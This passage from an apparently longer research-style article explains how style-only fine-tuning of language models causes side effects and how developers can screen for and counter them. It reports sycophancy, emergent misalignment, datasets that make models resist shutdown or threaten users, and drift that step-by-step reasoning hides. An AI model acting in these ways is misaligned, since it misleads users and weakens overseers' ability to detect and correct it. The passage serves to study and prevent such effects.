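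The persona explanation fits this case well, because conscious beings in human writing nearly always want to go on existing. A claim to be conscious expresses a belief about oneself rather than a way of speaking, so this case is quite different from "be warm". But a warm style can lead to similar claims. A model that says "I'm so happy for you" a few thousand times is making small claims about its feelings, and a developer may not want the other traits in the cluster to follow.

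Ishikawa and colleagues studied the effects on accuracy. They used reinforcement learning to make five small models express feelings, intentions and a sense of self when asked questions such as "Do you fear death?" As a control, they trained the same models with the reward reversed, which produced flat denials of any inner life. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which is far better practice than in most experiments in this field.

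All five expressive models scored lower than their controls on TruthfulQA, by 0.5 to 1.9 points, a much smaller loss than in the warmth study. Ishikawa and colleagues also report better resistance to sycophancy, but this is doubtful. Their score pools questions where the user suggests a wrong answer with questions where the user suggests the right one or nothing at all. It also counts only answers that a text search can find, and the expressive models stated their answers more explicitly. When a user objected and asked "Are you sure?", the expressive versions of Gemma and Llama changed their answers more often than the controls did, while the three Qwen models showed no clear difference.

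### One run per cell, and no reasoning

Hunter and colleagues trained each trait only once for each model and method. Repeated runs sometimes differed widely in Cao and colleagues' refusal experiments, so any single cell in the matrix could be quite inaccurate. Patterns that span hundreds of cells, such as drift, and effects that appear in all three models are more reliable.

The scores come from one judge. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, rescored 1,200 answers and mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.92 overall and between 0.69 and 0.95 for individual traits. But two language models can share a bias, and the researchers only spot-checked the scores against human opinion. Such a bias would most affect traits that depend on tone. For example, a judge that rates firm answers as hostile would produce a large drop in agreeableness like the one that followed certainty training.

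The researchers also tested the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may matter more than the choice of judge. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model became steadily more self-interested and more compliant with harmful requests as that share rose. With reasoning on, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on good advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but the change appeared at 90%.

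Both tests used the same weights, and the model's internal states had shifted steadily. Users who leave reasoning on may therefore see less spillover than the matrix shows, until an operator turns it off to save money. It isn't clear why reasoning hides the change. Kaplan found that the model's written reasoning was about as well behaved as its answers, so the model wasn't covering up bad intentions. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide roughly half as much of the change as real reasoning did.

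## How to screen a style-only fine-tune

A developer can screen a style-only fine-tune in seven steps, four before training and three after. No published study seems to have run all seven on one model, and the evidence for some steps comes from fine-tunes unrelated to style.

| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the rewritten answers with the originals | Inference from experiments on false training data |
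| 2. Try the instruction as a system prompt | Experiments on 24 traits, where it was a moderate predictor |
| 3. Ask models to predict side effects | Experiments on small artificial datasets |
| 4. Project the data onto persona vectors | Experiments on false and harmful data, not on style |
| 5. Train controls, several times each | Separate use of each control in studies of warmth and refusals |
| 6. Test each behaviour separately | Experiments on the single tests; the combination is inference |
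| 7. Apply a remedy and test again | Experiments mostly on harmful data, a few on style and sycophancy |

### Checking the rewritten answers

A rewrite that alters facts teaches the model false claims along with the style. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The model gave misaligned replies to 4% of unrelated questions after training on mildly wrong mathematics answers, and to over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. In all four subjects, the more strongly the original model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became after training. Those datasets consisted almost entirely of wrong answers, so a rewriter that gets one answer in 50 wrong should do much less damage.

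Ordinary content filters won't find the slips. When researchers trained models on single false facts about the news, a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any dataset, and GPT-4o, prompted to look for harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76 to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

The developer has to compare each rewrite with its original. A model from another family can list the claims, corrections, caveats and refusals in the original and check that the rewrite keeps each one. Corrections need particular care, because changing "No, that's wrong" to "I can see why you'd think that" may keep every stated fact but remove the disagreement.

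A person should then read a random sample of pairs, including some that the model passed. If $n$ pairs contain no faults, the true fault rate could still plausibly be as high as $3/n$. To be fairly sure that the rate is below 1%, the reader would have to find no faults in 300 pairs, six times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues checked.

### Trying the instruction as a prompt

The second step is to put the instruction in the original model's system prompt and run the tests planned for the trained model. This requires no training, so the developer can easily compare several wordings. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, a prompt's side effects moderately predicted those of training, so a developer who sees a bad result has good reason to reword the instruction before training. A good result is weaker evidence, since Llama-70b responded in opposite ways to the warmth prompt and warmth training.

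### Asking people and models to predict side effects

People are not very good at predicting side effects by reading the training data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary training data but change a model in ways a reader wouldn't expect, while earlier work had produced only dozens. Each dataset has about 150 requests and answers and makes a small Qwen model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or acting distressed.

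In one of their search methods, a language model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets, generated the data for each and trained a model on it. It then made small changes to the most successful descriptions and repeated the process. Together, the methods yielded 9,119 candidates, and 72% of these still raised the target behaviour when a stronger judge scored the results. The questions in one dataset are everyday ones unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

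The team then asked 21 machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and predict which of the eight listed behaviours each dataset would cause. The study covered 64 datasets and produced 168 predictions.

| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 86% | 57% |

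Random guessing does so well in the first column because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. This also raises GPT-5.6-sol's score there, because when it missed the target, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study caused. The model was still far better than the researchers at naming the target, although larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

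The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so an ordinary style dataset's may be easier. But a developer doesn't have a list of eight possible answers to choose from. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to propose four side effects without a list, none matched the target for 19% of the collection. Claude's forecasts were also weak in Hunter and colleagues' experiments.

It makes sense to show several models the instruction and a sample of rewritten pairs, ask them to predict side effects, and add their predictions to the list of tests. Recording the predictions before training also separates the few effects the developer expected from the many that might turn up by chance.

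A trial on a cheaper model can also help, though it is less reliable for side effects that are hard to predict, which are the ones a developer most needs it to reveal. Of the 6,575 datasets, 72% produced their side effect in all five other models that Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues trained. Among datasets whose effect none of three auditor models had predicted, only 53% did.

### Projecting the data onto persona vectors

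Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a developer could look for unwanted traits in training data with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, set out the recipe. The original model answers the same questions twice, once with a system prompt that asks for the trait and once with a prompt that asks for the opposite. A judge model keeps only the questions where both prompts worked. The vector is the difference between the average hidden states:

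$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar h_{+}(q_i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar h_{-}(q_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is one of $N$ questions, and $\bar h_{+}$ and $\bar h_{-}$ are the hidden states at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer with the trait and the answer without it, respectively.

To screen a style dataset, the developer runs the original model over each plain answer $a_i$ and its rewrite $b_i$, without training it, and measures how far the rewriting moves the hidden states along the vector:

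$$\text{shift}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\bar h(x_i,b_i)-\bar h(x_i,a_i)\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

In an invented example, a model's hidden state has only two numbers, and its sycophancy vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. A plain answer with the hidden state (1, 1) has a projection of (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4. Its warm rewrite, with the hidden state (2, 1.5), has a projection of (6 + 6)/5 = 2.4. The shift is 1.0, and dividing it by the usual spread of projections makes shifts in different traits comparable.

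Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far a fine-tune moves a model along a trait's vector and how much of that trait the model then shows. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' own experiments, the vectors distinguished false training answers from true ones but did not show which false answers would cause more misalignment. The team taught models 12 false facts using two kinds of training answers. One kind came from a model told to assert the fact and never admit that it was false, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. The first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but both kinds projected about equally on vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, and higher than true answers did.

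Friendly wording could also raise an answer's score on the sycophancy vector even when the answer contradicts the user. Nobody seems to have studied this, but Zehr found that cheerful text scores high on a similar measure. The developer can check for the problem by projecting warm answers that correct a mistake onto the vector. If they score as high as the rest, the vector is probably measuring tone.

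The same vectors are useful after training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues asked each trained model 50 neutral questions and measured how far its hidden states had moved. The largest shifts were towards dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, and they grew as the training answers became more wrong.

### Training the controls

A screen should compare the styled model with at least three others: the original model, a neutral fine-tune on the same conversations, and an opposite-style fine-tune like the cold models in the warmth study. The same model should write the training answers for all the fine-tunes, so that any habits they inherit from it largely cancel out when the fine-tunes are compared.

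Results from Kaczér and colleagues show why the screen needs a control. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.08% to 4.01%. Training it on secure code raised that rate to 1.34% and the share of incoherent answers from 1.1% to 10.7%. About a third of the increase in misaligned answers therefore occurred even when the code was secure. Training on good medical answers gave a rate of zero, so the control has to be trained on the same kind of conversation as the styled model. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

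One training run isn't enough to base a decision on. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues found that, for some of their datasets, the side effect didn't reappear when they trained on the same data again. Cao and colleagues found that refusal rates varied widely between random seeds.

### Testing each kind of sycophancy separately

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguish three behaviours that a single sycophancy score can combine. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that repeats the 5 when it would otherwise answer 6 shows sycophantic agreement. Repeating a correct claim is genuine agreement. Telling the user they are brilliant is sycophantic praise, whatever answer the model then gives.

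The researchers used only questions that the model could answer correctly when no one had suggested an answer. They found a direction in the hidden states for each behaviour, then added or subtracted it as the model generated text. This strongly changed the behaviour that the direction represented and had very little effect on the other two. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine 0.99) and nearly unrelated by layer 25 (cosine 0.07). Other models showed the same pattern.

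A style could therefore make a model praise users excessively without making it agree with them more, or the reverse. The tests should also measure genuine agreement, because a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score for avoiding sycophantic agreement. Although these behaviours can be steered separately, training may not change them separately, and warm training data could easily raise all three. Vennemeyer and colleagues also left out emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing, the forms of sycophancy that a warm style seems most likely to affect.

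The table combines their distinction with the measures from earlier experiments.

| Behaviour | Prompts | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Factual questions with free-text answers | Wrong answers and refusals, separately |
| Sycophantic agreement | The same questions with a false belief | Rise in errors over the plain version |
| Genuine agreement | The same questions with a true belief | Share of true claims accepted |
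| Giving in | Vague doubts and specific wrong suggestions after a correct answer | Share of correct answers abandoned, for each wording |
| Praise | Good and poor work that needs feedback | Praise given and faults mentioned |
| Refusal | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound harmful | A rate for each, on more than one benchmark |
| Hedging | Questions of mixed difficulty | Stated confidence, ECE and AUROC |

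The factual questions need four versions: plain, with an emotional cue, with a false belief, and with both, since the combination did the most harm in the warmth study. Some of the harmful requests should also come from a distressed user.

Standard questions can miss a side effect, as Dubiński and colleagues found with misalignment, so some of the tests should look like the training data. If the style came from long, personal conversations, those tests should be long and personal too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that best revive a suppressed behaviour have hidden states closer to those of the prompt used in training. A developer could therefore rank candidate test prompts by how close their hidden states are to those of the training conversations and start with the closest, although no one seems to have tried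 this for a style.

The developer should also use paired rewrites to estimate how much the judge confuses tone with substance. A person should read a sample of the answers that account for any large change.

### How many prompts, and how many runs

Small changes need more prompts than most of the experiments used. Suppose the neutral fine-tune flatters the user in 5% of its answers, and the developer wants to notice if the warm one does so in 8%. The number of prompts needed for each model is approximately

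$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The two rates are $p_1=0.05$ and $p_2=0.08$. A two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, gives $z_\alpha=1.96$. An 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the test's power) gives $z_\beta=0.84$. The number of prompts needed per model is 7.85 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,060.

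Giving both models the same prompts can reduce that number. If the warm model starts to flatter on 4% of prompts and stops on 1%, a test on the paired answers needs only about 430 prompts. Sampling several answers to each prompt helps less than it seems to, because answers to the same question tend to be similar. With $m$ answers per question and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the effective number of answers is the total divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$. A common misalignment test takes ten answers to each of 48 questions. If $\rho$ is 0.3, those 480 answers carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Inoculation Adapters* that their confidence intervals for this test ignore this correlation.

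Testing many behaviours also produces false alarms. If a fine-tune changed nothing, 24 independent tests at the 5% level would give 1.2 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one would be 71%. Dividing the threshold by 24 lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of prompts needed for each test to about 2,070. Running all 24 tests at the 5% level and repeating only the positive ones on new prompts usually takes fewer prompts. On average, about 0.06 false alarms would remain after both rounds.

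More prompts can't make up for too few training runs. If the rate of flattery varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the difference between one warm run and one neutral run would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points from chance alone, nearly as large as the 3-point rise. Detecting that rise with 80% power would take about eight runs of each model, even with unlimited prompts. Few developers will pay for eight runs of a large model. With three, they can still detect large changes, but they can't rule out small ones.

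### Changing the data first

If a side effect still appears in the second round of tests, the training data is the first thing to check. Deleting suspect examples did not reduce OLMo's sycophancy, but adding good examples has worked better, as SafeStyle showed with refusals.

Kaczér and colleagues developed a way to choose such examples. They measured how well an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned ones predicted each answer in a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. An answer's score is the extra loss of the misaligned models divided by the aligned model's loss. For example, an answer with a loss of 2.4 under the misaligned models and 1.6 under the aligned one scores 0.8/1.6 = 0.5. High-scoring answers are ones that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give. Many were refusals, which the researchers removed because training on them made the model's other answers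 less coherent.

Adding 5% of these examples to four harmful datasets cut emergent misalignment by 94% on average, and the models still learned the narrow task. For a warm style, the equivalent examples would be warm answers to which a model trained to be sycophantic assigns low probability. These should include many kind corrections. This version is untested, and the developer would have to train the sycophantic model first.

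### Inoculation prompting and what it leaves behind

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour during training and remove it afterwards. For example, if training on warmly worded data made a model agree too readily, a developer would put "agree with whatever the user says" before every training example and leave the answers unchanged.

When the training prompt includes a request to agree, the model can learn less agreement from the examples. Suppose a training answer begins with "Yes", and the model gives that token a probability of 0.1. Training pushes up the token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, here 0.9. With the request in the prompt, the model might already give "Yes" a probability of 0.8, so the push falls to 0.2. The request doesn't make the warm wording that follows more likely, so the model still has to learn it.

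*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on four kinds of flawed data. In one, the user's suggested answer to a mathematics problem was always right, so a model could learn to agree with the user instead of calculating. A model could learn the same thing from warm conversations with users who are mostly right. In all four settings, inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the skill being taught. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training generally worked better, which gives the developer an easy way to choose one.

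Inoculation has several drawbacks. The developer must already know the side effect, and in some cases inoculation made models comply more with harmful requests. The prompt must also be worded precisely. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested inoculation on student models whose teacher model had a preference for a particular animal. A training prompt about loving animals in general did not suppress the preference, but one that named the animal did. Results also vary by model. In tests by Kaczér and colleagues, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by only a third to a half in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, but it was effective in a 32-billion-parameter version.

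A deeper problem is conditionalization, in which a model learns to show a behaviour only when a prompt shares some feature with the training prompt. The unwanted behaviour can then return under similar prompts. Riché and colleagues found this with prompts that copied the structure of the inoculation prompt, shared its keywords or even negated it. If the same happened with a style, a user who wrote "don't just agree with me" might get more agreement. The wanted trait can become conditional too, so the model may be less warm than the developer intended.

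Styles seem able to spread despite inoculation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used risky advice written in German, Shakespearean English, capital letters or verse. Ordinary inoculation and a variant that marks suspect data with a special token both suppressed misalignment while letting the styles spread, though how much they spread varied.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) offer a partial fix in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They inoculate only the examples that may contain the unwanted behaviour. They put a clean set, 5% of the data, under varied ordinary prompts and repeat it until it makes up a quarter of training. In six experiments with three seeds each, this reduced the unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts more than standard inoculation did, and on average it kept more of the wanted trait. The unwanted behaviour was sycophancy in one experiment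 and a style in two others.

For a warm fine-tune, the clean set would be warm answers that correct the user. Letting sycophantic answers into this set made sycophancy spread much more, while accidentally inoculating some clean answers did little harm, so doubtful examples should get the inoculation prompt.

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an inoculation adapter, a small set of added weights that they first train to produce the unwanted behaviour. They freeze the adapter and attach it while the model learns the new task, then remove it. In three experiments, they found no hidden triggers left by the basic version, but it kept less of the wanted trait than a prompt did. One test, unusually close to a style fine-tune, taught a base model to write in capitals from data that was also sycophantic. Only the adapters suppressed any of the sycophancy, and only partly, though prompts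 were at a disadvantage because a base model follows instructions unreliably.

### Preventative steering and its audit

Preventative steering, also from Chen and colleagues, applies the same idea with a persona vector. During training, the developer adds a multiple of the unwanted trait's vector to the hidden states, $\tilde h=h+\alpha v$, and stops adding it afterwards. The added vector already supplies the sycophancy in the training answers, so training tends to move the weights less in that direction.

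In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, steering during training reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 97% on the smaller Qwen. It failed badly with reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen normally improved from 66% to 91% on school mathematics, but it stayed at 66% with an "evil" vector added during training and fell to 38% with a stronger one. Inoculation prompting didn't have this problem. A developer who uses a reward to teach warmth should probably avoid steering.

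Researchers had supported preventative persona steering largely because it left general ability intact. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) also checked refusals in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, using 13 steering strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 points within any series, but refusals changed a great deal.

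Steering against hallucination cut the share of harmful requests in HarmBench that succeeded from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 6% in the larger Qwen. Hallucination itself fell far less and stayed at 70% or more. Much of the safety gain may have come from restoring refusals that the hallucination data had apparently weakened.

Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and the benchmarks disagreed about their direction. The table shows harmful compliance without steering and at full strength.

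| Model | HarmBench | Unsafe requests in XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 14% | slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

A developer who ran only HarmBench on the larger Qwen would have seen no change. Steering also left a lot of sycophancy, with scores falling from at least 89% without steering to between 28% and 76% at full strength. Tang and colleagues trained each model once and give no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences could be noise. The large differences are reason enough to repeat every test after applying a remedy, including those the first version passed.

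### Concept ablation

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the unwanted concept away during training instead of adding it. The developer finds the directions in the hidden states that represent the concept and deletes that part of every hidden state while the model learns:

$$h'=h-UU^{\top}h$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the concept. If the concept is the first of two numbers, removing it turns a hidden state of (3, 4) into (0, 4). The model can't use the concept to fit the training answers, so it should fit them another way. This works for a style only if the style and its side effect have distinct directions. If a sycophancy direction also carries warmth, removing it would make a warm style harder to learn.

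Concept ablation has performed only modestly in independent tests. Across the nine experiments of Riché and colleagues, it balanced suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one less well than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did, though the uncertainty was wide. It was also among the methods that failed to suppress sycophancy in the model trained to write in capitals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested whether it could remove the traces that training on a narrow subject leaves in three small models. The traces shrank modestly, but substantial bias remained in all three.

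*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) describes a related method that has done better. It identified 20 internal features that control misalignment in a Llama model and penalised training only when it pushed those features in the harmful direction. Across six kinds of harmful data, this cut emergent misalignment by 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the trained task fell by about 4%. Finding the features required training a misaligned model and comparing it with the original, so a developer would need a model that already showed the side effect.

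The protection also weakened when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs. Misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties, apparently through other features in the same part of the model. A developer who uses a method like this should save copies throughout training and test the one that will be released, since it may be misaligned even if an earlier copy was not.
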